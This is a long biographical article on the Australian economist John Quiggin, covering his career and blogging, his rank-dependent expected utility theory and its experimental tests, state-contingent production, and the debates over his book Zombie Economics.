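# John Quiggin: economist, author and blogger

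## Education, university posts and public writing

John Quiggin (born 1956) is an Australian economist and a professor at the University of Queensland in Brisbane. Economists know him for rank-dependent expected utility, a theory of choice under risk that he first published in 1982. General readers know him for the book *Zombie Economics* (2010), his newspaper columns and a blog he has written since 2002.

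### From farm economics to Queensland

Quiggin earned degrees in mathematics in 1978 and economics in 1980 from the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. According to *John Quiggin*, an author page from the Bulgarian publisher Iztok-Zapad, he had first-class honours in both and won the University Medal in economics. Sources differ on whether he received his master's degree in 1983 or 1984.

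By then he had been working for some years. In 1978 he joined the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, the federal government's research office on farming and farm markets, and most of his early papers are about the risks that farmers face. The publication list in *Professor John Quiggin*, a page from the Risk and Sustainable Management Group, which he directed at Queensland, begins with a 1979 paper on price stabilisation in Australian agriculture. Papers follow on buffer funds, Australian farmers' perceptions of risk and how far they avoid it, wool prices, and whether rainfall insurance could be viable. The theoretical paper of 1982 appeared among these.

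His co-author on the 1979 paper was Jock Anderson, an agricultural economist at the University of New England in Armidale, New South Wales. According to the University of New England's *Jock R. Anderson*, Anderson was on leave from Armidale in 1978–79 as the Bureau's deputy director and chief research economist, so both men were working there when Quiggin started. Anderson later supervised Quiggin's doctorate at New England. The 1982 article, Quiggin's best-known work, became the core of his thesis, though it was published some five years before he had a PhD.

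Sources differ on the date of his PhD. The American Agricultural Economics Association (AAEA) profile *John C. Quiggin* gives 1987, while Iztok-Zapad and the biographies that cite his curriculum vitae give 1988. (He may have finished the thesis in one year and received the degree in the next.) They also differ on when he was the Bureau's chief research economist. AAEA lists him in that job continuously from 1983 to 1986. The accounts based on his CV place him at ANU's Centre for Resource and Environmental Studies in 1984 and 1985, and make him chief research economist only in 1986. The CV version is probably right. AAEA compresses other parts of his career too, listing him as a professor at ANU for all of 1991–95 when he seems to have reached that rank only in 1995.

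His later posts are less disputed. He taught agricultural economics at the University of Sydney in 1987 and 1988, was an associate professor at the University of Maryland in 1989 and 1990, and then went back to ANU until 1995. From 1996 to 1999 he was at James Cook University in north Queensland, first as professor and head of economics, then on a research fellowship. He held another research fellowship at ANU from 2000 to 2002 and has been at the University of Queensland since 2003.

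Quiggin spent only two years at Maryland, but the AAEA counts more than 20 articles and book chapters that he went on to write with economists from that department. His main collaborator was Robert Chambers, with whom he developed state-contingent production, an account of production under uncertainty that lists what is produced in each possible state of the world. His subjects also widened after he came home. Alongside the theory and farm papers, his publications in the 1990s include "Free lunches in the case for privatisation and deregulation" (1992), "A policy program for full employment" (1993) and "Does privatisation pay?" (1995).

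### Fellowships and honours

Fellowships from the Australian Research Council (ARC), the federal agency that funds university research by competition, have paid for much of Quiggin's time at Queensland. He won two Federation Fellowships, which were meant for a small number of leading researchers, and one Australian Laureate Fellowship, which later took over that role. At the time of his first Federation Fellowship, AAEA called the fellowships the most prestigious appointment open to researchers in Australia. The grants list in the University of Queensland's *Professor John Quiggin* gives the project for each of his three fellowships.

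Quiggin's first Federation Fellowship (2003–07) was for research on reform of the Murray–Darling, the river system that irrigates much of the farmland of south-eastern Australia. The project's title included property rights, uncertainty and institutions. Quiggin had been publishing on the river's salt problem since the 1980s. His second fellowship was for research on adapting to climate change under uncertainty. The University of Queensland dates it to 2007–12 and the Risk and Sustainable Management Group to 2008–12, probably because one counts from the year of the award and the other from the year the work began.

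Quiggin's Laureate Fellowship began in 2012, four years after the 2008 financial crisis, and the grant ran to 2019. Its subject was "black swans", events so far outside experience that nobody had listed them as possible. Most theories of choice under uncertainty, including Quiggin's from 1982, assume a complete list of possible outcomes and describe how people weigh them. He used the fellowship to study financial markets, and their effect on the wider economy, when that list is incomplete.

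The Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia gave Quiggin its medal in 1993 and elected him a fellow in 1996. Seriously Social's *John Quiggin* also lists distinguished fellowships from Australia's agricultural and resource economists (2004) and the Economic Society of Australia (2011), and a fellowship of the Econometric Society, the international body for mathematical and statistical economics. He has sat on the nominating panel for the Nobel prize in economics. He joined the board of the Queensland Competition Authority, a state regulator, in 1998, and was a member of the federal Climate Change Authority from 2012 to 2017.

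### The column, the blogs and the newsletters

Quiggin's regular public writing began with a fortnightly column in the *Australian Financial Review*, the country's main business newspaper. AAEA says the column started in 1992 and covered topics ranging from global warming to the labelling of genetically modified food. Other biographies give 1996 as the starting year, and no source explains the difference. The column ended in March 2012, and soon afterwards he wrote on his blog about "getting booted from the Fin".

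Quiggin (2012) marked the blog's tenth anniversary in *Ten years after*. He could date his first post only to June 2002, "plus or minus a few days", because a series of moves and crashes had scrambled the archive. After a reader checked the Internet Archive, Quiggin conceded in the comments that he seemed to be celebrating a couple of weeks early. The post also reprinted what he had written in the blog's first week, when bloggers of all political views were welcoming him and he had not found the internet so exciting since the early 1990s. He wrote in 2012 that this friendliness had not lasted, and he mainly blamed the argument over the Iraq war.

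Quiggin's blog offers commentary from what its masthead calls a "socialist and democratic viewpoint". He adopted this wording in April 2018, according to *John Quiggin — For socialism and democracy* (2018), a repost on the economics blog Mike Norman Economics. Until then he had called himself a social democrat on the blog. He explained that "socialist" had for years been an aspiration with no concrete content, whereas "social democracy" meant the welfare state he was trying to defend. After the financial crisis, nearly all the social democratic parties accepted austerity to some degree, and he decided that an aspiration was needed. He left out the older phrase "democratic socialist" because its purpose had been to disown Stalinism, which he thought was no longer necessary. A change of host later forced the site on to WordPress.com, and Quiggin announced the move in *Migration*, thanking the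 volunteer who had run the old server.

Around 2004, Quiggin joined Crooked Timber, a group blog written mostly by academics in philosophy, politics and the social sciences. By his own account, he "joined the rush" after watching it absorb many of his favourite independent blogs. He kept his personal blog for Australian matters and posted much of the rest on both.

After losing his newspaper column in 2012, Quiggin reconsidered where to publish. Large media sites had taken up blogging and drew far bigger audiences than he could, while Facebook and Twitter offered much of what had attracted people to blogs. He decided to put most of his effort into writing for several larger outlets, on condition that he could post the same pieces on his own site. This gave him more readers while keeping the discussion and a copy of everything on his blog. He was still doing this in 2026, when he also posted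 a *Guardian* article on the health of Australians over 70, written around his own 70th birthday and a triathlon.

Quiggin later began writing to readers by email, and by early 2018 he was sending a weekly letter to a list that had begun with about 60 requests. In *News from me, and about the blog*, Quiggin (2022) told readers that he was moving this letter to Substack, a newsletter platform, and asked whether they would like the blog to move too. Ten days later, in *My first Substack post*, Quiggin (2022) decided to run the blog in both places. By the following year he had two Substack newsletters, one a copy of the blog for people "who no longer look at blogs" and the other a roughly monthly account of what he was doing. In *Catching up*, Quiggin (2023) added a third newsletter, on another service, for friends and colleagues.

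### Readers as editors

Around 2012 Quiggin estimated that he had written about three million words since buying his first Mac in 1984, counting papers, newspaper articles and blog posts. His commenters had written perhaps ten million, in more than 100,000 comments. Quiggin makes use of the comments, though some are just conversation. The blog has a regular open thread, where Quiggin (2022), in *Monday Message Board*, asks for civility and sends side arguments and fixed ideas to separate threads called sandpits.

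In October 2005, Quiggin posted the full text of a draft book review on the blog Crooked Timber and asked for comments before publication. *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005), which carries his Crooked Timber byline, discusses a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil that predicts the Singularity, a point at which machine intelligence makes technological change almost instantaneous. The second commenter pointed out a mistake. Quiggin had described problems in which steady improvement needs exponentially growing amounts of computation, and had called them "polynomial in complexity". Computer scientists use "polynomial" for more manageable problems, in which the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. Another reader confirmed the point, and 42 minutes after the first complaint Quiggin replied, "Slack of me. I'll fix this ASAP."

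Other readers suggested edits to the prose. One noticed that "Not surprisingly" appeared twice in connection with Kurzweil, and Quiggin thanked his "team of unpaid editors". Another wanted him to cut the remark that no exponential trend can continue indefinitely, because it only prompted readers to look for exceptions.

Some of the comments challenged the substance of the review. Tyler Emerson, who knew the book well, objected to the statement that Kurzweil "dismisses" talk of physical limits on computing, since the book spends about a dozen pages on the question. Quiggin had also written that he waited six weeks for his copy to arrive from America, as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for the steamer, and took this as a sign of how little had changed outside computing. Tom T. replied that the delay was caused by publishing rights, not transport. Accepting either objection would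 have required Quiggin to give up part of his case, which is harder than correcting a technical term. While comments were still arriving, he added a note at the top of the post saying that they would improve the final version a lot and that this was one of the ways in which blogging worked really well for him. He never corrected the text of the post, which still contains the word "polynomial".

Quiggin sometimes takes the subject of a post from his readers. When he complained that climate sceptics had not revised their views after years of record temperatures, a regular Crooked Timber commenter called Cassander asked when he had last changed his own mind because of evidence. Quiggin was tempted to dismiss the question, but he answered with a post naming three issues on which his views had shifted: central planning, the use of violence in politics, and the best response to climate change.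 In August 2026 he offered to write on any topic chosen by a reader who gave $100 to his charity bike ride for cancer research, which led him to write about the economics of Taylor Swift.

Quiggin has argued for years that navies are obsolete, and in September 2026 he warned that he would not answer comments repeating the usual objections. He returned to the subject a month later in *The economic irrelevance of naval power* (Quiggin, 2026) to answer a military historian.

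### Semi-retirement

John Q (2023), in *John Q's personal newsletter*, reported the end of a three-year fellowship under which he taught in Queensland's politics, philosophy and economics programme. He did not want another such commitment. From 1 January 2024 he went half-time, with no teaching or administration, and Quiggin (2023), in *New Year, New Career*, described giving up his large office and most of his books. In the opening lines of his first letter of 2026, archived on Reletter under *John Quiggin's Substack Newsletter*, he said he expected that year to be his last in paid employment.

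In November 2026 the University of Queensland still listed Quiggin as a professor. Its catalogue has 499 of his works, the first from 1979. He now publishes more slowly than he did when he was writing journal articles by the dozen. His recent works include the books *After Neoliberalism* (2024) and *Public Policy and Climate Change* (2025), two co-written articles in 2025, and a 2026 review of a book by the free-market economist Bryan Caplan.

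Quiggin's blogging has not slowed in the same way. In 2026 he criticised the psychologist Jonathan Haidt in a post titled *Pet Haidt*, and around the same time he wrote about birth rates, an election in South Australia and the Fukushima nuclear accident. In another post from those months, he explained that he still thinks about decision theory and has one main project left, on how people reason when they are not aware of every possibility, which is close to the question behind the black swans grant. He has largely lost interest in journals, where rejection rates in economics run above 90 per cent. He leaves submissions to his younger co-authors, and he will referee a paper only if the editor sends him the manuscript directly instead of using the online system. His blog posts have no referees, and he noted that he can answer or ignore commenters as he pleases.

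## Rank-dependent expected utility: how people weigh risky outcomes

Quiggin's best-known work starts from expected utility, the standard theory of choice under risk. To value a gamble, a person gives each possible outcome a number (its utility), multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. Utility need not be proportional to money. Someone who has a million will refuse to bet it on a fair coin toss for a second million if the second would add less to her life than the first. But the theory uses probabilities without adjusting them, so a 2 per cent chance of a prize counts for twice as much as a 1 per cent chance.

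In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais proposed pairs of choices in which many people's preferences contradict expected utility theory. In one version, the first choice is between A, $1 million for certain, and B, which offers an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second choice is between C, an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, and D, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Many people pick A and D. They don't want to risk a sure million, but when they will probably get nothing either way, they accept a chance of winning that is one percentage point lower for a prize five times as big.

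No set of utilities can produce both choices. Let nothing have a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1, and $5 million a utility of u. If someone prefers A to B, then 1 > 0.89 + 0.10u, so 0.10u is less than 0.11. If she also prefers D to C, then 0.10u is more than 0.11. Economists cited Allais's paper for decades but didn't build a research programme on it until the late 1970s.

### From separate weights to ranks

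An obvious fix is to let people distort probabilities as well as money. In 1977 the economist J. Handa proposed replacing each probability with a weight that depended on that probability alone. This rule can lead to the absurd result that a person prefers a gamble to a sure sum larger than any of its prizes. Suppose she gives a 10 per cent chance a weight of 0.15 and a certainty a weight of 1, and takes money at face value. A sure $100 is then worth 100 to her. A draw from ten equally likely prizes of $99, $98 and so on down to $90 is worth 141.75, because the prizes add up to $945 and each gets a weight of 0.15. She will therefore choose the draw over the $100.

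Wakker (1989), in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, used a series of diagrams to show that the trouble comes from ties. Two prizes that differ by a cent each get their own weight, but two equal prizes become a single outcome with the combined probability, and its weight need not be the sum of the two separate weights. So cutting the top prize until it ties with the second can make the value of the gamble jump upwards. Ruling out such jumps requires weights that always add up, which (leaving aside some very strange functions) means using the probabilities themselves, as expected utility does.

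The *Journal of Political Economy* received many comments pointing out the error in Handa's article. It printed one, by Peter Fishburn. Mark Machina, then a graduate student at MIT, sent another, as did Quiggin, then a public servant writing an honours thesis.

Quiggin's solution was to make an outcome's weight depend on its rank as well as its probability. In *A theory of anticipated utility* (1982), he gave the example of a worker whose income is equally likely to be any amount, to the cent, from $20,000.01 to $21,000.00. The worker also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of winning a job that pays $1 million a year. The chance of earning exactly $20,439.72 is also about 1 in 100,000, but it seems odd to suppose he gives the two equal attention.

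To apply the theory, list the outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The value of the gamble is

V = w₁U(x₁) + w₂U(x₂) + … + wₙU(xₙ),

where U is utility and each weight is

wᵢ = f(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − f(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁).

The function f transforms the probability of getting a given outcome or a worse one. It is non-decreasing, with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. An outcome's weight is the increase in f when its probability is added to the total probability of all worse outcomes. If f(p) = p, the model reduces to expected utility.

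The weights always add up to 1, however finely someone divides the outcomes. The value of the ten-prize draw is therefore an average of numbers between 90 and 99, so it can't exceed the value of a sure $100. If f is steep near 0 and near 1 and flatter in between, the worst and best outcomes both get extra weight. This could explain why the same person buys both fire insurance and a lottery ticket, which has long been a puzzle for expected utility.

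It also allows the Allais choices. Someone can prefer both A and D if f(0.01) > f(0.90) − f(0.89), that is, if a 1 per cent chance of nothing matters more when it removes certainty than when it is added to an 89 per cent chance of nothing. The table uses illustrative numbers: f(0.01) = 0.05, f(0.89) = 0.80 and f(0.90) = 0.81, with utilities of 0, 1 and 1.2.

| Gamble | Expected utility | Rank-dependent expected utility |
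|---|---|---|
| A: $1m for certain | 1 | 1 |
| B: 1% nothing, 89% $1m, 10% $5m | 1.01 | 0.76 × 1 + 0.19 × 1.2 = 0.988 |
| C: 89% nothing, 11% $1m | 0.11 | 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 |
| D: 90% nothing, 10% $5m | 0.12 | 0.19 × 1.2 = 0.228 |

With the same utilities, an expected-utility maximiser takes B and D, while the rank-dependent chooser takes A and D. Rank-dependent theory allows someone to choose A and D but doesn't require it. With these weights, this happens only if the utility of $5 million is between about 1.05 and 1.26.

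### Faulty axioms and repeated discoveries

Economists usually want a formula not only to fit people's choices but also to follow from axioms, which are simple conditions on a person's preferences. The key axiom behind expected utility is independence. It requires that if you prefer one gamble to another, you still prefer it after mixing both with the same third gamble. The Allais choices break this rule. Quiggin kept independence only for 50–50 mixtures that combine outcomes of the same rank. This forced f(½) to equal ½, a restriction that later versions of the theory dropped.

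His derivation was wrong, however, because the 1982 axioms were too weak to guarantee that f never falls or that it stays at or below 1. If f falls anywhere, some outcome gets a negative weight, and improving that outcome lowers the gamble's value. Quiggin and Wakker fixed the problem in *The Axiomatic Basis of Anticipated Utility* (1994) with a small change to the axioms, mainly a stronger requirement that people prefer better outcomes and better chances of getting them. Quiggin has since said that Wakker was the main author, and that he was glad his own mistakes had led to the collaboration.

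Quiggin first called his theory "anticipated utility", using "anticipated" only as a more general word for "expected". He had assumed that no other generalisation of expected utility could respect dominance, the rule that a person should never choose a gamble that offers worse chances throughout. When other such theories appeared, he adopted the name "rank-dependent", which Chew Soo Hong and Larry Epstein had proposed.

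Several people found the same formula by other routes. David Schmeidler had a version for events with unknown probabilities in 1982. In 1987, Menahem Yaari published a version in which utility is proportional to money, so the weights alone determine a person's attitude to risk. Allais published his own version the same year. John Weymark and Udo Ebert reached the formula by studying inequality, where the ranks are people's places in the income distribution.

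The theory spread furthest through psychology. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Its probability weights resembled Handa's. To avoid his problem, Kahneman and Tversky assumed that people first discard any option that is plainly worse than another. Their 1992 revision, cumulative prospect theory, used rank-dependent weights instead. Kahneman received the Nobel prize in economics in 2002. AAEA has described Quiggin's model as the most widely accepted resolution of the Allais paradox, and the economics index EconPapers listed 1,473 citations of the 1982 article in May 2026.

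The publisher's description of *Generalized Expected Utility Theory* (Quiggin, 1992) presents the model as an extension of expected utility theory, based on less restrictive assumptions, rather than a rejection of it. For many problems, maximising rank-dependent expected utility amounts to maximising expected utility with altered probabilities, so economists can keep most of their methods.

### Do weights really depend on rank?

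Many experiments have estimated weighting curves from gambles with only two outcomes, which reveal little about the effect of rank. In *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, Bernheim and Sprenger (2020) used gambles with three outcomes. A typical gamble gave a 40 per cent chance of $30, a 30 per cent chance of $24 and a 30 per cent chance of $18. They raised the $24 prize to $29 and asked how far they could cut the $18 prize before the subject stopped preferring the change. Then they asked again with the $30 prize lowered to $23.

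The $30 or $23 prize is the same on both sides of each comparison, so under expected utility it should not affect the answer. But lowering it from $30 to $23 makes $24 the best prize instead of the middle one. If weights depend on rank, the weight on $24 changes and the acceptable cut should jump, from $1.67 to $3.22 using Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates.

It hardly moved. The experiment had 153 subjects at Stanford, ten of whom Bernheim and Sprenger left out of the main analysis for inconsistent answers. For these probabilities the average cut was $4.34 when the other prize was above $24 and $4.31 when it was below. Over three sets of probabilities, the implied change in weight lay between +3 and −3 per cent, whereas curves fitted to the same people's choices between simpler options predicted falls of 22 to 46 per cent. (The sign depends on the direction of the comparison. Here it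 runs from the lower prize to the higher one.)

This could mean that the subjects did not distort probabilities at all. To check, Bernheim and Sprenger varied the probabilities while keeping the ranks fixed, and found clear distortion. They estimated that the weighting curve was about 19 per cent less steep between 0.4 and 0.7 than between 0.7 and 0.9. So the subjects did distort probabilities, but apparently without regard to rank.

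In a further experiment, Bernheim and Sprenger split one of a gamble's prizes into two nearly equal ones. Under Handa's separate weighting of probabilities, the split should suddenly raise the gamble's value, while under rank dependence there should be no sudden change. Subjects instead valued the split gamble less. Bernheim and Sprenger suggested that people dislike complexity and prefer gambles with fewer outcomes.

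The first reply came within months. In *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger's Experiment*, Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues (2020) objected that subjects had faced 980 questions, most of them about nearly identical gambles, with only a few dollars at stake in each. They argued that subjects coped by taking shortcuts, above all by ignoring the prize that was the same in both gambles. Anyone who ignores that prize will show no effect of rank, whatever their real preferences. They pointed to a 1997 study by Elke Weber and Britt Kirsner, who prevented this shortcut by asking subjects to price gambles instead of choosing between them, and did find rank dependence.

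The original experimenters had already run a smaller experiment with no common prize and still found no effect. They then recruited 697 people online for seven versions of the test, reported in Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger's *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice* (2022). They displayed the gambles visually, trained subjects in the probabilities, and in six versions reduced the number of decisions to nine. Some versions had prizes four or sixteen times as large. In some tasks they made the "common" prize differ by $1 between the two sides, and the answers shifted accordingly, so subjects were not ignoring it. The average change in weight with rank was about 1 per cent, with a standard error of 3 percentage points.

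Bernheim and colleagues also made the good point that boredom and low stakes should blur every subtle feature of people's choices. Yet the original subjects still distorted probabilities in the usual way, and it is hard to see why boredom or low stakes would remove only the effect of rank.

Wakker (2023), in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence*, was not persuaded. He argued that the difference between the options motivates subjects, not the size of the prizes, and in most of the new versions with real payments the added amount was still $5. Only one paid version raised it, to $20, and there Wakker saw a possible effect of rank. The estimated change was about 15 per cent, roughly two standard errors from zero, but in the opposite direction to the one the usual theory predicts. The $24 prize (or its scaled-up equivalent) seemed to carry less weight as the best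 prize than as the middle one. Wakker cites earlier work by Michael Birnbaum and William McIntosh that found weights falling when an outcome moved from the middle to an extreme, and he regards this as more damaging to prospect theory than finding no change.

His other argument is that the possible replacements for rank dependence have problems of their own. Suppose a gamble offers a 1 per cent chance of nothing and a 1 per cent chance of each of 99 different prizes, all just over $1. If people weighted each probability separately, Tversky and Kahneman's estimates imply that they would value this gamble at $6.90, more than six times its largest prize. Adding a dislike of complexity does not look like a reliable solution either. In Wakker's count of the literature, three papers mostly found that people prefer fewer outcomes, nine mostly found the opposite, and five found about as much of each.

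Bernheim and Sprenger responded in the same journal in 2023. Wakker (2024) disputed their response in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger (2023)*, an angry note that the journal had said in advance it would not publish. By his account, their main complaint was that he had ignored or misunderstood the part of the experiment that varied the probabilities. He denied this, but conceded that he had not noticed that this part did not rely on the curve-fitting he had attacked. He also admitted mistaking Dutch guilders for euros when he described the stakes in a rival study, but calculated that the stakes were still almost three times those in most of the paid versions of the 2022 experiment.

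The stakes objection is still partly open because nobody in this exchange ran a large version of the test with big differences and real money. But the case for rank dependence as an exact description of how people choose among three-outcome gambles now looks weak. Wakker himself lists 59 reported violations of prospect theory. Economists still use it because it fits many other findings, and because the obvious alternative brings back the error Quiggin set out to correct.

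### Describing choices and judging them

Quiggin built the theory to fit what people do, but he kept some rules he thought they would endorse on reflection. In a 1982 passage that Bernheim and Sprenger quote, he wrote that transitivity and dominance "command virtually unanimous assent", even from people who sometimes break them. Transitivity means that if you prefer X to Y and Y to Z, you prefer X to Z. He gave up full independence. Experiments can't settle whether a rational person may do the same.

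There is some intuitive support for saying yes. In expected utility theory, a person's caution about risk comes entirely from the curve of her utility for money. Wakker remarked in 1989 that most people are briefly disappointed when they first hear this, because the curve seems to describe how much someone values money, not how she feels about risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak develops this thought in her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. The arithmetic matches Quiggin's, with her function r(p) equal to 1 − f(1 − p). But Buchak interprets the weights as how much a person cares about her guaranteed minimum compared with the chance of something better, rather than as a distorted view of the probabilities. She thinks reasonable people can differ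 in how much they care about the minimum.

The main difficulty arises when choices come in stages. Suppose an event with an 89 per cent chance comes first and, if it happens, settles the prize at $1 million in the first Allais pair and nothing in the second. If it doesn't happen, the person chooses between a sure $1 million and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. Someone who prefers A and D will plan to take the sure million in the first case and to gamble in the second. But if she gets to choose, she faces the same choice in both cases. She will therefore break one of these plans, unless she cares about prizes she can no longer win or sticks to plans she no longer likes.

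Buchak answers that a person who sees this coming can plan around it, and that doing so isn't irrational. She may be right, but an expected-utility maximiser never has to plan around it. That seems the best reason to keep expected utility as a standard for good decisions, even where it describes people's actual decisions badly.

### Production under uncertainty and unforeseen possibilities

Quiggin's other major theoretical work, with Robert Chambers, concerns what producers can do about risk. Economists had usually modelled a farmer as choosing an amount of input, such as land or fertiliser, and then waiting for the weather to determine the harvest. In the simplest of these models, the farmer can use more or less input but can't choose which kind of weather to prepare for.

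Farmers can influence how much their harvests depend on the weather. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a farmer has a season's labour to spare. If she spends it on drainage, she will harvest 10 tonnes of wheat in a wet year and 2 in a dry one. If she spends it on irrigation, she will harvest 6 and 5. In the theory of state-contingent production, wet-year wheat and dry-year wheat are different products, and she chooses between them much as she might choose between wheat and wool. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu introduced the idea in the early 1950s, but economists made little use of it for studying firms, and James Tobin called the approach "graceful but empty". Chambers and Quiggin gave it content by applying the modern theory of costs, most fully in their book *Uncertainty, Production, Choice and Agency* (2000).

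One advantage is that the description of the farm contains no probabilities. Quiggin regards it as a logical confusion to mix the farmer's beliefs about how likely a drought is with the technology, which determines what she can grow in one. Economists can also work out a good deal about production without assuming that she maximises expected utility, such as what it costs her to make the harvest the same in every kind of year.

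The approach also makes it easier to see how insurance changes behaviour. If an insurer covers drought losses, the farmer has less reason to irrigate and more reason to drain, so her dry-year harvest gets worse. AAEA lists agricultural insurance among the applications, along with price stabilisation, futures trading and the control of pollution from scattered sources. Measurement is harder, because a farm's records show only the harvest in the weather that came, not what the same preparations would have produced in other weather.

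Both rank-dependent expected utility and state-contingent production require a complete list of what might happen. Quiggin and the economist Simon Grant have studied people who lack one. This is hard to model because anyone who could name the missing possibility would be aware of it. In standard formal models of awareness, a person cannot believe that there is something she has not thought of. Grant and Quiggin proposed in 2013 that she can reach that conclusion by induction. Events have surprised her before, and she can see that other people overlook things she knows about, so she is probably overlooking something too.

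They used this to defend a version of the precautionary principle as a rule of thumb, which favors options that leave less room for unpleasant surprises when such surprises seem likely. The rule is necessarily loose because she may infer from past surprises that her list is incomplete, but she can't infer a probability or a utility for whatever is missing from it.

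## His case against market liberalism, in books and policy disputes

Much of Quiggin's policy writing is also about who bears risk and whether financial markets price it correctly. He criticises market liberalism, his name for the pro-market policy ideas that were dominant from the 1970s to the 2008 financial crisis. Others call these ideas Thatcherism, neoliberalism or, in Australia, economic rationalism.

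Quiggin was attacking market liberalism long before the crisis. In 1980 the economist Wolfgang Kasper and four colleagues forecast that Australian income per person would grow by 1.7 per cent a year under the old policies of tariffs and regulation, and by 3.8 per cent if the country freed its markets. In a 2001 review that he reprinted in *Quiggin vs Williamson the home game* (2011), Quiggin pointed out that governments had since carried out nearly all of the free-market programme, and that growth since 1975 had averaged 1.8 per cent. This counts against the forecast, but it doesn't show that the reforms failed, because nobody knows how Australia would have done without them, and the growth figure includes some years before most of them.

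### Zombie Economics

Quiggin's *Zombie Economics* came out in hardback in September or October 2010; booksellers list different months. Some sources give only 2012, the year of a paperback edition with an extra chapter. Quiggin uses "zombie" to mean an idea that economists and politicians go on using after the evidence has refuted it. The first edition covers five such ideas, most of them refuted by the global financial crisis.

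The first is the Great Moderation, a period of unusually steady growth that began in the mid-1980s and many economists took to be permanent. Quiggin's paper *Six refuted doctrines* (2009), which covers much of the same material, quotes a 2007 column in which Gerard Baker of the London *Times* gave most of the credit to deregulated finance. In 2009 Baker called the column his "biggest intellectually missed opportunity".

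Stephen Williamson, a macroeconomist then at Washington University in St Louis, wrote the longest hostile review of the book. Williamson (2011), in *A Defence of Contemporary Economics*, replied that the economic calm is plain in the data, and that by 2011 few economists still held the view Quiggin was attacking, that it would last. Williamson is probably right about economists, but Quiggin's better point was that the calm had persuaded governments to rely on interest rates alone to manage the economy.

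The second idea is the efficient markets hypothesis, the claim that an asset's market price is the best available estimate of its value. Quiggin accepts that one version stands up well, namely that it is very hard to forecast share prices from past ones. The version that matters for policy is that prices make the best use of all public information, which implies that nobody could allocate investment better than the market. His counterexample is the dotcom boom of the late 1990s, when investors put about a trillion dollars into speculative projects, including optical fibre networks that nobody needed yet. Many people called it a bubble at the time, but those who bet against it, like George Soros, lost money because it lasted longer than they expected.

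The libertarian Cato Institute's *Book Review Zombie Economics* (2011) objected that bubbles are easy to spot afterwards. The economist Robert Shiller called American shares overpriced in December 1996, when the Dow Jones index stood near 6,400, and in 2011 it was above 11,000. This is a good argument against trying to get rich by spotting bubbles. But Quiggin's case against letting markets direct investment only requires prices to be wrong, and they can be badly wrong for years without anyone knowing when they will change.

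Williamson had first criticised the book on his blog, where he wrote that market efficiency is simply an assumption of rationality, has no implications and therefore can't be wrong. Quiggin (2011), in *"Not even wrong" is not praise*, was delighted, because he had accused the hypothesis's defenders of making it untestable. In his longer review, Williamson defined the hypothesis as "the testable implications of arbitrage", which is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that it has no implications.

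His other, stronger objection was that finance economists call a market efficient when traders have used up the easy profits, even if the economy as a whole could still be improved. Traders could price a coal company's shares perfectly without counting the damage from its smoke. So the hypothesis alone doesn't provide a case against public investment, though the book says it does. Quiggin had been more careful in the 2009 paper, where he added the condition that there were no other market failures.

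The third idea is dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE), the dominant style of macroeconomic modelling. Economists who use it derive the behaviour of a whole economy from the choices of households and firms that plan ahead rationally, and often treat all households as one. In *Time to bury the zombie economics that led us into the crisis*, Quiggin (2010) complained that these models had neither predicted the crisis nor provided much useful advice when it came. He found more than 1,000 articles on DSGE from 2010, most of them written as if the crisis had not happened. He wanted models in which people suddenly notice possibilities they had disregarded, which is close to his own theoretical work on awareness.

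The Cato Institute reviewer, who disliked most of the book, thought this was the only idea Quiggin had refuted. Williamson disagreed, arguing that DSGE is a framework economists have used to build models that contradict one another, so it makes little sense to reject them all at once. He added that a good model may imply that nobody can predict a crisis, because people who saw one coming would act on it. He did concede that the models designed to guide central banks had left out credit and banking, which was a large part of Quiggin's complaint.

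They also disagreed about rationality. Williamson held that an economist who sees irrational behaviour has the wrong model, and that even a person with schizophrenia has a rationality of their own. Quiggin answered in *The poverty of rationality* (2011) that defenders of rational self-interest switch between two definitions of it when challenged. I think Quiggin's argument is stronger if Williamson means what he wrote, because an assumption that fits any behaviour can't be a reason to prefer one model to another.

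The fourth idea is trickle-down economics, the claim that policies that benefit the well-off will eventually help everybody. Quiggin's evidence comes from the United States, where median household income, after inflation, rose from $44,000 in 1973 to just over $50,000 in 2007, or 0.4 per cent a year, while the incomes of the richest soared. Allowing for smaller households raises annual growth to 0.7 per cent. The share of Americans below a fixed poverty line was 11 per cent in 1974 and 12.5 per cent in 2007.

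The Cato reviewer replied that these are not the same people. New immigrants tend to start at the bottom, so the median can stagnate while everyone in the country does better. Williamson pointed out that a low-skilled worker is far better off in the United States than in Malawi, but this only shows that it is good to live in a rich country. He also argued, more relevantly, that high top tax rates may discourage people from training for skilled work, and that the damage would take decades to appear.

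Privatisation is the fifth idea. The 2012 edition adds austerity, meaning budget cuts during a recession, which Princeton University Press describes as a return to ideas from before Keynes. Quiggin had already argued in 2010 that stimulus works, citing countries that spent early and heavily to fight the crisis, such as Australia, Canada and China. Three countries are not much evidence, and Canada also had closely supervised banks that came through almost unharmed. He was also careless in comparing New Zealand with Australia. He wrote that by 2000, after radical free-market reform, New Zealand's income per person was a third below Australia's, but the Cato reviewer noted that it had already been 23 per cent below in 1980.

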